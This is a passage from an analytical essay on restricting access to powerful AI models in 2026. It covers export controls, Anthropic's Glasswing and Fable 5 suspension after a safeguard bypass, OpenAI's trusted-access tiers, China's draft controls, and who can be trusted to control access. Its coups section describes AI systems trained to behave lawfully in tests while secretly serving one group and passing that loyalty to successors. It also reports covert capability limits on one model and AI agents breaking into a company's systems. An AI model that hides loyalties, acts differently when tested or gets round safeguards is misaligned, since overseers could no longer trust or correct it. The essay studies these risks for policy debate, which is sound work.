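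Foreigners can lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with their conduct. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign person anywhere. The order came in an unpublished letter, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. At a G7 lunch in June attended by Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, that would harm its own AI companies as well as the economies that build on them.

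In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy analyst Saif Khan similarly expected much of the world to lean a little more towards Chinese open-weight models as a result. If he is right, a restriction meant to keep a dangerous capability under American control also moves some harmless users to models with fewer safeguards.

### What do poorer countries depend on?

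Many governments want AI that no foreign company can switch off. CNAS counted one government-backed project of this kind in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026. The ten countries that joined in the first half of 2026 were all low- or middle-income, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea.

Few of these countries can train a competitive model from scratch. Most national models whose origins are public are foreign open-weight models that local developers have adapted, for example to work better in local languages. Chavez analysed an earlier version of the same data and found 36 recorded cases of developers building on an existing model, 14 of which used Meta's Llama. Egypt, Thailand and Uganda have used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

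Open weights let these countries keep the models they already have, but don't guarantee access to future ones. Muse Spark shows that Meta may keep its best models closed, and Chavez thinks Alibaba is moving the same way. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as far-reaching as a ban on public release.

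In October, China then proposed export controls on the weights of some very capable models, including any with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) that were trained on data China considers important. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and open-source exports would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing. The draft would therefore still allow open release, but it would let Beijing decide which of the largest models leave the country.

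In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, and considers what it means for countries that want their own AI. A ministry that has built a health service's chatbot on Qwen would keep its copy of the model. But if it couldn't get later versions, the chatbot would gradually fall behind, and replacing the model could take months. A country that turned to Chinese models because Washington might cut off its access would then depend on Beijing's decision to keep releasing them.

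More countries are training their own models. About 40% of the national model projects that CNAS tracks now start from scratch, partly because governments fear losing foreign suppliers. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

Poorer countries also have a lot to lose from misuse. They have fewer hospital beds per person and waited longer for COVID-19 vaccines, so an engineered virus would probably harm them most. Their governments may reasonably want cheap open models in general and still prefer that nobody publish one that could help a novice start a pandemic.

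### Is it fair to burden a billion people to stop a few?

Some people object to restrictions even if the economic cost is small. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks restrictions are currently a greater threat to innovation and liberty than open models are to security. It also values open models as protection against a government that might interfere with people's access to information.

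The moral argument behind this is that the law normally waits until people do something wrong or start planning it, while a general restriction burdens everyone because of what a few strangers might do. If a billion people use AI, and between one and 10,000 of them attempt a disaster each year, there are between 100,000 and a billion harmless users for every attacker. Anyone who wants to restrict them all should have to show that the restriction works, that no milder measure would be enough, and that it prevents more harm than it causes. Courts in many countries apply a similar test, called proportionality, when a law limits a basic right.

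The harm of a restriction depends on how much each harmless user loses as well as how many there are, and each may lose little. Suppose a restriction takes one hour a year from each of a billion people. Together they lose about 114,000 years, roughly the time that 2,900 people lose if each dies 40 years early. If the restriction cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives a year on average and seems well worth the hour. If the disaster would kill only 100,000, it saves 1,000 lives a year on average, and the case for it is much weaker. These numbers are invented and leave out people who lose a job or a medical discovery instead of an hour.

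Supporters of restriction reply that societies already accept such burdens. In the United States, people need a federal licence or permit to buy most explosives. Laboratories must register to keep the most dangerous pathogens, and the FBI checks the staff who handle them. Nearly all of these people are harmless, but few of them would call the rules tyranny. The potential victims of an attack have done nothing wrong either, and their claim to protection is at least as strong as other people's claim to convenience.

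The reply shows that burdening harmless people can be justified, but not that restricting AI is, because hardly anyone needs dynamite or anthrax, while a great many people use AI for ordinary work. A closer comparison is pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that criminals can turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, American shops have had to keep it behind the counter, limit how much each customer buys and check identification. Millions of people with colds put up with these rules because a few people make methamphetamine, but they can still get the medicine.

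The filters on Anthropic's Fable models are a similar measure, since they leave most of the models' uses open to everyone. The comparison also suggests improving the filters by letting biologists with an honest reason get past them without too much trouble.

Open weights are the hard case because a developer can't publish a model's ability to translate documents and reliably hold back its ability to help with a weapon. Removing dangerous material from the training data works only partly. Keeping the weights closed therefore denies people every benefit in the right-hand column of the table to prevent a few uses. That could be justified if the model helped attackers a lot and they had no good substitute. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily. If attackers can download something just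 as good elsewhere, only harmless users lose out, and almost nobody is safer.

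## What restrictions have been tried, and what happened?

In 2026, AI companies and governments restricted several powerful models, mostly because the models had become good at hacking. These cases are weak evidence on premise 5 of the argument from distrust, that restricting access would make harm much less likely, because hardly anyone involved tried to measure the effect. They are fairly good evidence of the downsides of restrictions and who bears them.

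### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. It argued that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing a model this good at hacking. The organisations, its partners in Project Glasswing, maintain widely used software, and Anthropic wanted them to fix it before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic expected many rivals to reach the same level within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

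Anthropic reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Some companies were also fixing flaws faster. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

The figures for open-source software look much worse. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's ledger of its findings. On 2 November, the ledger covered 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked only 217 (about 0.6%) as fixed. Garrity called this a staggering failure.

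That judgment is too harsh, because the ledger covers Anthropic's scans of open-source projects and leaves out what the partners found and fixed in their own code. Programmers also can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and people have to check most findings before reporting them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October.

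The ledger also seems incomplete, since it lists far fewer patches than the 629 in Anthropic's separate count for the same date. Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even by Anthropic's higher November count, most of the reported flaws had no known fix.

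Some of the reports also wasted volunteers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also be a sign of success, because programmers may have fixed the flaws before criminals learned of them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

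Nobody has measured whether Glasswing prevented any break-ins. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, eight weeks after the first 50, so a researcher could in principle compare how often intruders broke into each group during those eight weeks. The comparison would be weak because the period is short and Anthropic did not choose the groups at random.

The benefits were also narrow at first. About 200 organisations had been admitted by June, while Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. Fixing widely used software protects everyone who installs the update, which makes the limited access less unfair. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing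 spreads its wings*, doubts how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit, because many of them struggle to apply fixes.

### Filters for the public, exceptions for the vetted

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to the public and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, with new filters it judged "robust enough for a general release", but kept Mythos 5 for approved partners.

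The filters were probably almost finished on 2 June, so the two statements may not conflict. Outsiders had also spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the filters in a public bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

The filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write emails would hardly notice them, but a biologist would notice them constantly, because most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker Opus 4.8. The figure also doesn't show what share of the blocked requests were harmless, which we would need to know to judge how precise the filters are.

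Users knew when a filter had sent them to a weaker model, but Anthropic also made Fable 5 less useful to people building rival AI systems without telling them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". People can appeal against a restriction they know about or switch to another model, but someone who doesn't know an answer has been made worse may rely on it.

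OpenAI has a broader scheme for vetted users, called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Who it is for | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals for work such as analysing malicious software or testing a patch |
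| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with stronger checks | Fewest refusals, including for simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed |

The levels differ mostly in which tasks the model will do, and OpenAI did not intend the third to be much more capable than the first. Safeguards still block vetted users from tasks such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to use phishing-resistant logins, which make it harder for a criminal to get in with a defender's stolen password.

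This scheme reaches far more people than Glasswing did. In April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use the model in products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). That could help a small hospital with nobody to apply for access or use the model directly. OpenAI's announcement in May offered examples and praise from partners as evidence that the scheme works, but gave no count of flaws fixed, honest applicants rejected or dishonest ones approved.

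### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

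Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

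Anthropic considered this minor. It found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these tests are right, the suspension did not block access to the help that Amazon's method had unlocked, because anyone could get it from other models.

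Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back on sale. But it also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. On 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

The directive is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to what the demonstration showed. A small bypass can be the first sign of a bigger one, and officials may not have known on 12 June how much Amazon's method could bypass. Since Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on at any time, a short pause for testing would have done fairly little harm. But this would not explain why the pause applied only to Anthropic, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things and stayed on sale.

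*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics suspected a political motive behind the directive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or was just an extreme security policy. He found it absurd to allow exports of advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from the British. Others thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was.

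On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after a 19-day absence, but Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models. A new filter stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made Fable 5 slightly less useful. Other models would still do what the filter was meant to block.

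One useful result of the suspension was that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners started drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes someone beyond existing tools (its uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would have scored very low on uplift, and a scale like this might have prevented a worldwide shutdown.

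### The limit on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit because of security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first such request the US government had made to an American AI company before a model's launch.

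Accounts differ on how much control the government had. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI told the government who the partners were but didn't need its approval for each one. The memo is probably more candid, because Altman was telling employees what to expect, but it reached the public second-hand.

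OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). It was voluntary in the narrow sense that OpenAI received a request rather than an order. But Altman told staff about it less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's model offline, so OpenAI almost certainly knew that refusing might lead to similar action.

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it, writing that government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, developers and cyber defenders. The company thought GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

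*Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gave 9 July as the date for the wider launch, so the limit was due to last about two weeks. It was much less disruptive than the Fable 5 suspension because nobody lost a tool they were already using. It is unclear whether the limit made anyone safer.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

The government was still building a regular process for reviewing models when these two cases arose. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June inviting companies to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before any other partner received them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

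The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The test is classified, and the agencies that review a model also help choose the partners who get it first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Secrecy may stop adversaries from learning which abilities worry the agencies most, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats every company alike.

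A clause in Trump's order stated that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require a licence for Fable 5. The clause limited only what officials could do under that order, so it did not protect companies from licensing under other laws.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, they told companies that open-weight models, including those from China, would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The White House had not yet decided to publish the framework and might never do so. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that formal regulation would be obsolete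 within 48 hours and strangle innovation.

The exemption is partly realistic, because the United States can't make a Chinese company hand over an unreleased model, and anyone can test an open-weight model once it is out. But review before release is most valuable for models whose release can't be undone, and the framework reportedly leaves them out.

The framework is secret and voluntary, so outsiders can't tell whether it has delayed a dangerous model or led a company to fix one. A short public notice after each review, naming the model and any delay, would give them some of this information without revealing the test.

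### China's draft export controls

China's draft controls of October 2026 would work almost the opposite way from the Fable 5 directive. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

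The American directive stopped foreigners from using a model that stayed on Anthropic's computers. The Chinese draft would restrict transfers of the technology but not that kind of use. The Chinese approach is a more precise way to keep a capability in the country, because ordinary users abroad would lose very little. It would do less to prevent misuse, since a foreign criminal could still misuse a Chinese service unless the service's safeguards prevented it.

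China's commerce ministry said that one aim of its draft export rules was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The simpler licensing promised for open-source exports fits badly with preventing misuse, because criminals can also download published model weights. The draft makes more sense as an attempt to keep China's lead in certain technologies while letting its open models spread.

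Although the draft list was not yet law when China published it, companies immediately had to start registering exports of the listed technologies in advance. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is too early to know whether registration has held back any release.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

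A dispute in December 2026 was over restricting knowledge. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, messages and passwords secret. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

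On 5 December, the two companies responded in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause mainly delays the people who would design replacements.

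The case for withholding a particular attack is much stronger than the case for stopping research. Software researchers already keep flaws secret for a while, often 90 days, so programmers can fix them. Flaws in cryptography may need to stay secret longer, because replacing a widely used method can take years. But research into how methods fail has to continue in the meantime, because people need it to design and test the replacement.

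A pause is also hard to keep secret. Like the physicists in Bostrom's story of easy nukes, cryptographers everywhere can now guess that there is something to find. The National Security Agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret. That is a reason to want a second opinion from someone who only defends, though it doesn't make the agency's request wrong. Outsiders can't yet judge how much danger there is, because access to the findings is restricted.

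### Speed, precision and fairness

| Restriction | Who was shut out | Stated reason | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview | Everyone except about 50 and later 200 organisations | Hacking ability without good enough safeguards | Two months until the public got Fable 5 with filters | Many flaws found, but most of those reported to open-source projects had no known fix |
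| Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 | Everyone, for most biology and many security requests | Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Since 9 June, with fewer blocks in later versions | Weaker answers for some honest users |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Unvetted users, for sensitive security work | Keeping attack tools from criminals | Still in place after the June expansion | Thousands of defenders invited; no published results |
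| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Officially foreigners, in practice everyone | A reported bypass of safeguards | 19 days for Fable 5 | A stricter filter and new commitments |
| US request on GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 companies | Security concerns | About two weeks, as planned | OpenAI's objection to making it routine |
| China's draft controls | Foreign recipients of listed technology | Preventing misuse, among other aims | Not yet final | Registration of exports in advance |
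| Limits on cryptography findings | Nearly everyone outside the two companies and the government | Preventing new attacks | In place on 5 December | A dispute over whether research should slow down |

The Fable 5 case shows that a government can cut off a closed model within hours, but can't target the order precisely if the company knows too little about its users. Anthropic didn't know its users' nationality, so a rule meant for foreigners ended up applying to everyone. Narrower restrictions of this kind require companies to know more about their users, which means honest people lose some privacy. Filters can be narrower without identifying anyone, because they screen requests rather than people. But they can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who asks the same question, which is largely why trusted access exists.

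Restricting a model before release was less disruptive than suddenly withdrawing it, because nobody had come to rely on it yet. Companies also did not have to choose between breaking the law and abandoning their customers. This is a reason to start with narrow access and then widen it, rather than release a model without restrictions and then issue an emergency order.

The government's record on fairness was poor. It stopped Anthropic with an order and OpenAI with a request, and later exempted open-weight models from review, without publishing a standard that explained the differences. Foreigners, including those Anthropic had hired to build the model, lost access because of their citizenship. The companies' own restrictions depended more on people's work, which is a better guide to what they need but favours people with an established employer.

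Nobody has shown how many attacks any of these restrictions prevented. The best indirect evidence is Anthropic's report in September that it had seen no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. We would expect this if vetting and filters worked, but also if criminals already got all the help they needed from weaker models on general sale.

Companies could at least measure how often their filters make mistakes. Outside experts could review a random sample of blocked requests to estimate how many were harmless, and send test requests to see how many dangerous ones get through. Measuring whether early access protects vetted organisations is harder, but a company that admits them in batches could use a lottery to decide the order among equally urgent cases. It could then compare how often intruders break into the organisations admitted early and those still waiting.

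## If people cannot be trusted, who can be trusted to control access?

Every restriction on AI requires someone to decide who gets access, usually a company or a government agency. These organizations are also made up of people, so if distrust of people is a reason to restrict access, it is also a reason to distrust the people who control access.

### Jefferson's question and Madison's answer

The objection is much older than AI. In his *First Inaugural Address* of March 1801, Jefferson answered the claim that man cannot be trusted to govern himself by asking, "Can he, then, be trusted with the government of others?" He also asked whether anyone had found "angels in the forms of kings" to govern people instead.

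Jefferson's question is a good reply to a misanthrope who wants to restrict AI, but a weaker reply to the minority argument. That argument assumes only that there are fewer controllers than users, so fewer dangerous people have access to the model. Each controller, however, has far more power than an ordinary user.

Thirteen years earlier, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison started from an equally low opinion of people but drew a different lesson. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control the government. Since neither is true, a government must be able to control the people and must also control itself. Elections were the main safeguard, but Madison thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. Members of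 each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay.

Applied to AI, Madison's advice would therefore be to restrict access to what is dangerous and give several people with different interests the power to stop whoever controls access.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard made the best-known version of the objection for AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the developers of frontier models. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models.

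Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they could for a computer or a pen. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead. People inside the companies would still have the full model, which can do much more. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, he thinks this difference in power will be too great for a society to survive.

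He also expects it to attract people who want power. They would steal the model, spend perhaps $100 million training their own, or seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control access. The licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. This adds to Jefferson's question, because even if the first controllers are unusually decent, the job will keep attracting ambitious people. Controllers may therefore be more likely than members of the public to abuse a powerful model.

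Howard is less convincing on whether wide access would be safe. He quotes the French philosopher Joseph de Maistre, who thought man "too wicked to be free", and argues that the success of the Enlightenment proved de Maistre wrong. Mass education and universal suffrage did turn out well, but neither enabled one person to kill a million others.

Howard also argues that governments should regulate the use of models rather than their development, because a model can't do harm until it is used. The Hugging Face intrusion is a problem for this view. It happened during a test and involved an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only to finished products would have come too late.

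### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how concentrated access to AI could help a small group take over a country.

Coups have always needed many people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could weaken this protection:

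1. **AI replaces the people who might refuse.** A leader who has automated much of the army and civil service needs far fewer soldiers and officials. If the AI systems obey the leader rather than the law, nobody is left to disobey an illegal order or warn a journalist.
2. **AI systems have hidden loyalties.** Other officials would probably object to an army that openly served one person. But an executive or engineer at an AI company could train a model to behave lawfully in tests while secretly serving them. The army and ministries might then install it themselves. If the model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
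3. **One group has exclusive access to the best models.** It could run huge numbers of copies as strategists, hackers and weapons designers. Rivals with similar models might discover the plan and resist it, but rivals with much weaker ones might not.

A head of state could rely mainly on the first method. A company executive has no army to automate, so would probably need hidden loyalties or exclusive access.

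Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems that can replace people in jobs where refusal matters. A hidden loyalty is also harder to create than the flaws researchers have planted with poisoned training documents, because a disloyal model would have to do more than react to a particular phrase. It would have to recognise its opportunity and avoid detection for months. But the plotters would not have to automate a whole army, since replacing one unit might have been enough in Moscow.

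The danger, if it is real, is a clearer argument for sharing the best models among several powerful institutions than for letting everyone download the weights. Someone with a chatbot at home can do little about a coup, but a parliament, a court or a rival company with a comparable model could do much more. The argument also applies to models that a company uses in secret, which no rule about public release would affect.

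### Comparing the danger from many with the danger from few

Suppose, using invented numbers, that with wide access there is a 1% chance each year that individuals will cause a catastrophe, and that restriction cuts this to 0.1%. Restriction then removes 0.9 percentage points of risk. On this measure, it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.9 points to the yearly chance of equally grave abuse by those who control access.

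A small group could easily create a risk of that size. Suppose 20 people control the best models, each has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to seize power in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. By the earlier formula, the yearly risk is about 1%. The public needed a billion users to reach a comparable risk, because so few of them would try and nearly all who tried would fail.

The break-even point changes if the two disasters are not equally bad. If a lasting dictatorship would be twice as bad as the catastrophe that individuals might cause, restriction is the worse choice once it adds more than 0.45 points to the risk of dictatorship. If the catastrophe would kill most of humanity, many people would accept a much larger risk of dictatorship to avoid it.

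Governments and AI companies would have powerful models even if the public had them too, so the danger from these controllers counts against restriction only to the extent that restriction increases it. Suppose the yearly chance of grave abuse by controllers is 3% with wide access and 3.2% with restriction. Restriction is still better if it lowers the chance of equally grave abuse by the public by more than 0.2 percentage points, even though controllers are the greater danger either way. Critics who list the terrible things a government could do with AI are mostly describing dangers that exist with or without restriction. To make their case, they need to show that restriction adds much more than 0.2 points.

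Nobody knows how great the risk is from either individuals or controllers. The share of individuals who would attempt a catastrophe could be anywhere in a ten-thousandfold range, and trials haven't shown how much the latest models would help them. For controllers, the history of coups may be a poor guide, because past plotters needed many people and plotters with AI may not. Corporate secrecy and government classification can also hide abuse. The conduct of today's controllers offers some evidence, but only from disputes with much lower stakes.

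### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026. The designation allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Claude, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

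The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called one of the designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

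In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. It reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing military work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News, she thought that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger that allows the government to blacklist a supplier.

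Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposes a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

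Each side had a reasonable worry about the other. An army that depends on a private company's software has good reason to ask who can change it, especially given the danger of hidden loyalties. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, so its refusal was more like that of the KGB officers in Moscow than like a hidden loyalty. According to Lin, the government punished it for speaking out.

Officials who can use security powers to punish a critic could also use control over access to reward friendly companies. The case doesn't prove that they have done so. But the Fable 5 suspension applied only to Anthropic, and the June executive order left the threshold for reviewing models secret, so companies can't check whether they are all treated the same. The appeals ruling may also make such powers easier to use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes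 that a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

### The break-in at Anthropic

Well-meaning controllers can also lose control of what they guard. In early October 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, and that their AI agents then found a way in through business software made by other companies in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and staff messages.

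Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered some of its systems but said that model weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude were safe. Anthropic had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the rules of its testing programme, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, according to Inc. Russia.

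Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it benefits if people find the result alarming. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, studied the findings and also considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

The break-in shows that a company's secrets can leak through systems separate from those that hold its model weights, though it doesn't show that a thief could have taken a model. Inc. Russia reports that the messages came from a service where staff discuss Anthropic's most advanced models. A spy who could read the messages might learn whom to bribe or blackmail, which is how Howard expected people to get hold of restricted models.

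### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on keeping AI systems under human control. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that, a week before the firings, OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with that researcher to disappear.

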